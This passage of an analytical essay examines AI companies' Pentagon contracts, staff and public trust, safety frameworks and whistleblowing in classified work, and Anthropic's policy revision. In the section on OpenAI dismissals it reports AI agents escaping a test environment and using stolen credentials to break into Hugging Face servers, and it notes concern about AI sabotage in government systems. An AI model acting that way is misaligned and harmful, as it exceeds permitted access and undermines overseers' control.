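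By this reasoning, OpenAI and Google were more exposed than Dow, because both had published bans before they took contested contracts, while Dow had never promised to stay out of war. An AI company could also prepare people in advance, for instance by telling recruits that its limits on military use may change. But the participants judged a company as consumers, from brief descriptions, with nothing at stake. An AI researcher may have chosen an employer because of the promise, which should make the breach feel worse, or may know why the policy changed and forgive it. Google also dropped its weapons pledge almost seven years after publishing it, while an experiment lasts minutes. The result therefore makes a penalty for broken pledges likely, but does not show how large it would be in a laboratory such as DeepMind.

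In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), the psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers and colleagues argued that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites, by condemning bad behaviour, falsely signal that they behave well themselves. They tested this explanation in five studies. Participants thought better of a person who condemned a wrong, and found condemnation more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. They also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had simply lied about their own conduct. In the fourth study, the hypocrites admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned, and participants no longer thought badly of them, although the hypocrites' actions still contradicted their values. In the last study, hypocrites confessed to an unrelated wrong instead, and this did not improve participants' opinion of them.

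The last two results are relevant to how executives apologise. In March 2026 Altman regretted rushing OpenAI's deal but did not regret its terms. If people judge companies as they judge individuals, this would not have satisfied critics of the terms, but they might have been satisfied if he had said plainly that OpenAI had given up a limit it once defended. At Google, Turner would have accepted a similar admission from the leaders who signed the 2018 pledge.

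The findings also suggest that if Anthropic later accepted terms similar to OpenAI's, people would probably judge it more harshly than a company that had never criticised anyone. Amodei's leaked memo called OpenAI's protections "safety theater", which implies that Anthropic's own are real. However, the findings are about individuals and may not fully apply to organisations. Staff can change after a company makes a promise, and employees who didn't make it may not feel bound by it.

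In *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), the management scholar Vanessa Burbano measured how hard people worked rather than what they thought of the company. She hired workers through an online labour platform for a real, paid job. She randomly chose whether each worker heard the employer's position on a divisive political issue, and which side the employer took. Workers who disagreed with the position were less motivated than those who heard nothing, while those who agreed showed no significant gain.

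In a company with a divided workforce, an enthusiastic defence of military work could therefore lower the effort of those who disagree without raising anyone else's. However, Burbano's workers had a short task and no colleagues, and their work had nothing to do with the employer's politics. Someone who objects to military work but is building a model for the Pentagon is contributing to what they oppose, which could further reduce their motivation or lead them to ask for a transfer, an option the online workers did not have. High pay and interesting problems might also keep an AI researcher working hard despite disagreeing. The experiment is good evidence that a public stance can affect work as well as opinion, but it cannot show whether staff at an AI laboratory would test a model less carefully after a speech they disliked.

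### Palantir and the people who apply

A company can avoid much of this harm by hiring people who already agree with it. Palantir, which took over much of Maven after Google left, makes its support for the military part of its public identity. Its CEO, Alexander Karp, wrote in August 2020 that the company shared "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values and commitments" and that "we have chosen sides". In April 2026 Palantir posted on X that Silicon Valley owes the country a moral debt, and YouGov then polled the public on that statement in *Technology and Society* (2026).

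Statements like these affect who applies. For example, if 30 of 50 graduates who accept military work applied to such a company, but only 5 of 50 who object to it did, about 86 percent of the applicants would accept military work. A survey of the company's hires would then show broad agreement with the chief executive, even if he had never changed anyone's mind. Aiken and colleagues found that people who had worked on Pentagon projects felt more positive about them than people who had not. Experience may have reassured them, or they may have taken the work because they already approved of it, and a single survey cannot distinguish these explanations.

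Palantir has faced dissent despite self-selection among its employees. In 2019 The Washington Post reported that employees had petitioned Karp over the company's software for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but the company renewed the contract. Karp told CNBC in March 2024 that Palantir had lost employees over its support for Israel and would probably lose more. NPR reported that 13 former employees published a letter in May 2025 accusing the company of abandoning its founding principles in its work with the Trump administration.

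People who join a company to support American soldiers have not necessarily agreed to help deport migrants or support another country's war. Selection seems to work for the mission applicants have heard about, and less well when the company finds new customers. Karp did not mislead anyone about his position on Israel, which he stated loudly, and some staff left in response to that honest justification.

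Much of the organised opposition to Palantir comes from outside the company. *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, a sympathetic account of the protests in the left-wing magazine In These Times, describes a campaign called Purge Palantir that often works with employees in other industries who don't want their own companies to buy Palantir's software. Even by its account, tech workers who protest are a small fraction of the workforce. A lack of protest among Palantir's employees is poor evidence that the company's arguments are persuasive, because many of the people they failed to persuade never worked there.

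Self-selection may also weaken safety culture, although nobody seems to have tested this at Palantir. A workforce that agrees about the mission may include fewer people who would ask whether a customer should have the product at all, but it may also argue less about politics and so find it easier to discuss technical faults. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic recruited many of their staff with promises about benefiting humanity or making AI safe, so they cannot assume their staff share the views that Palantir selected for.

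### What the public thinks

The public accepts more military AI than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026, just before the Anthropic dispute became prominent. Respondents rated six uses, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

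In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and the autonomous lethal system lowest. But that system averaged below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, where it scored 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5.) The system was described as defensive, which probably raised its scores.

Support for military uses of AI was most closely tied to what people thought of AI in general. Each extra point on a seven-point measure of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support across the six uses combined, though it did predict lower ratings of the autonomous weapon. Jungherr and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they could not tell which attitude came first. Someone who enjoys a chatbot may be more relaxed about the army using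 one, or someone alarmed by military AI may come to think worse of chatbots.

Two American polls then asked about the dispute itself. On 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy institute. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67 percent said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. Asked to choose, 53 percent would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29 percent would require them to give the military full access. Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March, after the government had blacklisted Anthropic. In its *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47 percent sided with Anthropic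 and 31 percent with Hegseth.

Most of the public evidently did not accept the elected-government argument as a reason for a company to drop its limits. But Republicans' answers varied widely with the question. In the first poll, 65 percent agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits, and 43 percent would still let AI companies do so when the alternative was full military access. In the second, which named Hegseth and Anthropic, only 14 percent of Republicans sided with the company. The polls had different samples and took place two weeks apart, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, many people seem to favour limits in principle and then follow their party when they learn who is arguing. In ITIF's poll, 56 percent of respondents also knew little or nothing about the dispute.

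These answers show who people think should decide, not whether they believe the companies. Polls on trust are unfavorable to the companies. In February, 14 percent of respondents said they trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military, while 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board. In August, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) described AI companies and their leaders as disliked and too influential with lawmakers. Johnson (2026) writes in an opinion article, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, that most voters do not trust those leaders to act in society's best interests. People who already distrust a company over jobs and privacy can't lose much more trust in it over a Pentagon contract, so a contract might barely lower trust in a national poll but lower it a lot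 among the company's admirers.

Public trust in the military has fallen too. Aiken and colleagues compared their AI professionals with a 2018 public survey in which Americans had more confidence in the military to develop AI than in almost anyone else. That comparison is now out of date. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reports that the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 70 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2026. A company that defends a contract by citing the military's reputation now has less public confidence to draw on than Google had during Maven.

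Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point gap in 2024. This change can't simply be attributed to the Pentagon deal, because the gaps for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X also widened, and the White House had changed parties in between. Anthropic, new to the ranking, had a gap of only 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026), although Republicans had sided heavily against it in March. One reason may be that few people follow these companies closely. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), which asked an open question about six AI firms, most respondents didn't know enough to tell them apart. Among those who had a view, several praised Anthropic's position on military use and surveillance, and Palantir and xAI drew the most criticism.

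### What nobody has measured

None of this evidence shows that a company's justification changed how many people joined it, how many stayed, or how much they believed its promises about safety. To show that, a researcher would need answers from the same employees before and after an announcement, which Google's published survey figures from 2018 do not provide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have better data from 2026, but none of them has published it.

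Before-and-after figures also need a comparison group, because trust in a company may fall for reasons that affect the whole industry. By mid-2026 nearly every leading American AI lab had some agreement with the Pentagon, so it would be hard to find a similar company without one. Researchers could instead compare Google employees who had heard of the classified contract with those who had not, though people who follow such news probably differ in other ways.

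Researchers could avoid that problem by reusing the CSET design and randomly varying the employer's explanation of a single contract, including one version that later proves false. Detecting a fall in trust from 60 to 50 percent would require nearly 400 respondents in each group, more than twice as many as answered the whole CSET survey.

People who never applied are the hardest to study. When the CSET researchers asked 72 AI professionals whether concerns about the Pentagon had ever affected their careers, the most common effects were on where they had worked and which projects they had taken. But everyone who answered already had a job at an AI company. A student who read about the Gemini contract and chose to work at a hospital or a university instead appears in no company's records. As with Dow's interviews, the total could stay steady despite the loss. To identify such students, researchers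 would have to question them before they chose an employer and again after they took a job.

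## Whether safety commitments hold in classified work

AI companies promise to test powerful models for severe dangers and to hold back any that are too risky. A recruit could reasonably expect these promises to cover every model a company supplies, including those on classified networks, but the companies' documents only partly support that expectation.

Usage policies offer little protection in classified work, because OpenAI and Google accepted any-lawful-use clauses that override most of their published rules. Safety frameworks are harder for a customer to override, since they govern what a company does before it hands over a model.

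### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks through its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), under which it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover "all publicly deployed models" and any internal model that poses much greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. A version of Claude built only for national security agencies does not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic may add other models voluntarily, and a report on the public Claude probably applies in large part to the government version. But the two can differ in which requests they refuse, which matters a great deal in military use.

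The policy warns that AI systems with access to sensitive assets might carry out sabotage, and adds that this risk "may come to apply to AI systems deployed within government". It also lists weapons development among the fields where automated research could upset the balance of power between states. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

Secrecy would limit what outsiders learned even if a report covered a military model. Anthropic may redact material to comply with "national security restrictions, or contractual obligations with third parties", but it must disclose that each redaction exists. The policy requires outside review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. Reviewers may publish criticism of Anthropic but may not disclose matters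 of national security.

One clause of the Responsible Scaling Policy probably applies to Pentagon contracts. It requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, to review major contracts for consistency with it. But the policy covers only the worst harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves surveillance and autonomous weapons to the usage policy. A targeting error that killed a hundred civilians could therefore occur without violating the Responsible Scaling Policy.

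The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to frontier models that the company plans to deploy externally, and to major changes in how it deploys an existing model. Since that wording does not depend on who the customer is, a model for the Pentagon would seem to qualify, and one altered to refuse fewer requests might need a new assessment. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups.

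The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a review before the general release of any model that had reached a dangerous level of capability. Gemini would have needed that review before its public release if it had reached such a level. But reviewers of a public release judge a model with its commercial filters in place, and Google has agreed to adjust those filters at the government's request.

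Extending all three frameworks to military models might add less protection than their titles suggest. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in the *AI Safety Newsletter* issue "Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security" that none of the three companies had robust commitments against releasing AI they judged highly dangerous, even to the public.

### What the laws reach

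The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties under the Act even if an army buys the same model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which seems to include the Pentagon. However, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and developers may redact their publications to protect national security. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's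 approach. Neither state can compel a company to publish classified information, because federal law overrides state law.

The duty to report incidents also has a practical weakness. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but a company that cannot see a classified network may never discover incidents there.

These laws therefore regulate the company more reliably than they regulate the military's use of its product. They can require Anthropic or OpenAI to have a framework and follow it, which may improve the model the Pentagon receives, but they give the public almost no information about what happens afterwards.

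### Following one failure through a secret system

Suppose an analyst asks a model on a classified network to summarise intercepted messages, and the model invents a threat. On a commercial service, company staff might find the exchange in their records, look for similar ones and correct the next model. On a classified network, most staff may not see the exchange. Google and Anthropic reportedly cannot see how the military uses their models on classified networks, and OpenAI has not explained how much its cleared researchers can see.

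The Pentagon may well catch a model's error itself, but it would have trouble comparing it with errors elsewhere. If the model gave made-up warnings to both a hospital and a military command, each could think its own case was an accident, while someone who saw both might recognise a fault in the model.

A company engineer with a security clearance may hear about the error but is allowed to discuss the details only with people who have the right clearance and need the information for their work. That could exclude the engineer's own manager, the head of safety and the board. Microsoft may have had a similar problem in Israel, where some staff could know things they were not legally allowed to tell headquarters.

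Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the company's scaling policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command, and the board receives quarterly updates. The company also promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so that many people can object if the public version misleads. These channels work for classified failures only if the recipients have clearances or the engineer can describe the fault without the secret details. For example, it may be safe to report that a model invents threats when messages are incomplete, even if the messages themselves must stay secret.

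Knowing about a failure also does not give the engineer the power to stop it. Google gave up any veto over lawful uses, Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, and OpenAI's power to block requests depends on a clause it has not published. In most cases a cleared employee can advise the customer, warn the company or refuse to keep working. The company can then withhold its next model or end the contract, but both are slow ways to respond to an error in a current operation.

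An employee who gets no answer has some legal protection. Federal law forbids defence contractors from punishing staff for reporting a violation of law related to a contract, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract or a manager responsible for investigating, but may not give classified information to a newspaper or an outside AI auditor. The law refers to contractors and grantees, but the 2025 agreements were "other transactions", which are legally neither procurement contracts nor grants, so a court might have to decide whether the law covers them.

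Losing a security clearance can end a person's classified work even if they are not fired. American courts rarely review the merits of these decisions, although federal rules forbid agencies from revoking a clearance as retaliation. California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, but an engineer who only installs the system may not qualify.

In 2024, before the classified contracts, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better protection (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". A military contract adds a customer with its own reasons for secrecy. It may also make a supplier more reluctant to complain publicly, especially since Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic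 for its speech.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The most prominent recent dispute about speaking up at an AI company began with a security failure and did not concern a military contract. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

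METR published its report in late August. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI that cited new reporting and research suggesting the company may have limited the outside audit. About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

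OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the specific violations.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and the joint letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing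 material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news outlet.

Neither side has published enough to show who is right. Unauthorised access to an executive's email would be an ordinary reason for dismissal at any company, though Wang's explanation would largely answer that charge if the IT records supported it. Korbak's case depends on what he told METR and what his instructions allowed. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for withholding these details, and the people it dismissed have an interest in presenting the dispute as one about safety.

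Even a fair dismissal can discourage colleagues from speaking if the company does not explain it clearly. In their letter of 8 October, the three wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI and making employees afraid to speak. Staff who do not know which act broke the rules may avoid legitimate conversations with auditors as well as forbidden ones. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff which kinds of disclosure remain safe, without publishing anyone's personnel file.

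Staff on a classified project would find it even harder to tell which disclosures are safe to make. Because more information is secret, a manager can cite more rules against an employee who raises a problem, and outsiders are less able to judge whether the manager cited them fairly.

### From one promise to another

People who cannot inspect classified work often judge a company by promises they can check. A simple calculation shows when this is reasonable. Suppose 60 out of 100 companies keep their promises even when doing so is against their interests. An observer who knows nothing else about one of the 100 should put the chance that it is among those 60 at 60 percent.

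Suppose an observer believes there is a 60 percent chance that a company will keep its safety commitments in classified work, and the company then revises a promise under pressure. If 20 percent of companies that keep their commitments would do this, and 80 percent of those that break them, then among 100 such companies, 12 of the 60 keepers and 32 of the 40 breakers would revise a promise. Keepers make up 12 of those 44 companies, so the observer's belief should fall from 60 percent to about 27 percent.

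A good explanation can limit the loss of trust by showing that many honest companies would have made the same change. If half the keepers would have made it in those circumstances, the companies making the change would include 30 keepers and 32 breakers, and the observer's belief that the company is a keeper would fall only to about 48 percent. But an explanation helps only if it fits a keeper better than a breaker. An excuse that any company could give would leave that belief near 27 percent.

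The size of the drop also depends on the starting belief. Someone who gave the company a 5 percent chance of being a keeper would lower that to about 1 percent, a fall of 4 points instead of 33.

These percentages are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes, too strongly, that one trait governs every promise a company makes. A firm may protect customers' privacy carefully and neglect safety tests because different managers, budgets and laws govern each. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that two promises depend on the same trait, and otherwise sees no connection between them, the revision of one should still reduce belief in the other, but by less, from 60 percent to about 44.

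### Anthropic's revision during the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic published a new version of its scaling policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei and set his deadline. The earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described "a public commitment" that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The new version dropped this language. It divided the old requirements into steps Anthropic would take whatever its competitors did, and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic would not follow alone.

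The company kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it called a roadmap. In announcing the change, the company said that the goals were not "hard commitments" but that it would openly grade its progress (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its core safety promise was that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace. It also said its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the planned security measures might be impossible without help from governments. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, 2026). This applies the rival argument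 to other AI developers instead of hostile states.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old rules, declaring a model dangerous could have forced Anthropic to stop development. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. If he is right, a strict commitment can harm safety culture by giving the people who test models for dangerous capabilities a reason not to find them.

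Critics said the new policy leaves Anthropic to judge itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said there were "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases", because the company promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, largely accepted Anthropic's reasons but argued that it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before it releases more powerful models. It also argued that a company that blames a lack of coordination should push harder for regulation.

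#### Revising and breaking

Karnofsky argued that loosening a policy is not always dishonourable. Anthropic had always been able to change its policy, and an escape clause allowed it to lower its protections if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It also published the new text and its reasons before reaching the higher danger levels. Secretly ignoring the old policy would have been much worse.

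But many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to do so. Karnofsky conceded that it was easy to get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Even if the policy's text allowed the revision, Anthropic may have gone back on what its employees told outsiders.

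Openness also cannot fully replace a binding promise. People value a commitment to pause because it should hold even when pausing requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic removed its commitment when its leaders expected that they might soon have to make one. Karnofsky wrote that they saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Announcing the change is good evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence that the company will honor the next promise that is hard to keep.

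In an earlier article, Mowshowitz reported that some people now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, because one company's revision is weak evidence about a competitor with different leaders, though other companies may conclude from it that they can loosen their own policies without much penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy, in a comment quoted on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

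#### Whether the Pentagon caused it

The timing led some reporters to connect the revision with the military dispute. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed it "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign." CNN's report, carried by CP24, was more careful and called any connection unclear. The pressure was already public, since Axios had published *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) nine days earlier.

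The known history mostly suggests that Anthropic did not loosen its safety framework to please the Pentagon. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, months before the Pentagon and Anthropic started negotiating over GenAI.mil. The revision gave up a promise to pause training, which Hegseth had not asked Anthropic to drop. Two days later, Amodei refused Hegseth's demand and kept the terms the Pentagon wanted removed.

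The Pentagon dispute may still have had a smaller influence on the revision. Anthropic listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the change, and the administration creating that climate was also threatening the company. Williams and Freund noted that the new policy also removed nuclear and radiological risks, and references to cyber operations, without explanation. These subjects matter to an army, but they suggested that Anthropic may simply have decided such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Managers might also have chosen the publication date because of the dispute, even though the text was nearly finished. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon caused the revision. Dated drafts and board minutes would settle most of these questions.

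Anthropic's two decisions that week are also evidence of how closely its promises in different fields are connected. It loosened one commitment under commercial pressure and kept two others under government pressure. Suppose a company that keeps its promises is four times as likely to refuse a demand like Hegseth's as one that breaks them. An observer whose confidence that Anthropic keeps its promises had fallen to 27 percent after the revision should then return to 60 percent. Someone who thinks the fields are separate should instead trust the military limits more and the promises about dangerous models less. This second reading is better because the company chose differently in the two cases.

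The defence that Anthropic revised its policy openly is much harder to use for classified work. Anyone can compare the new scaling policy with the earlier versions, which Anthropic keeps on its website. Outsiders cannot do this when a company loosens a filter on a secret network or signs an amended contract that officials redact, and they would not know that anything had been revised.
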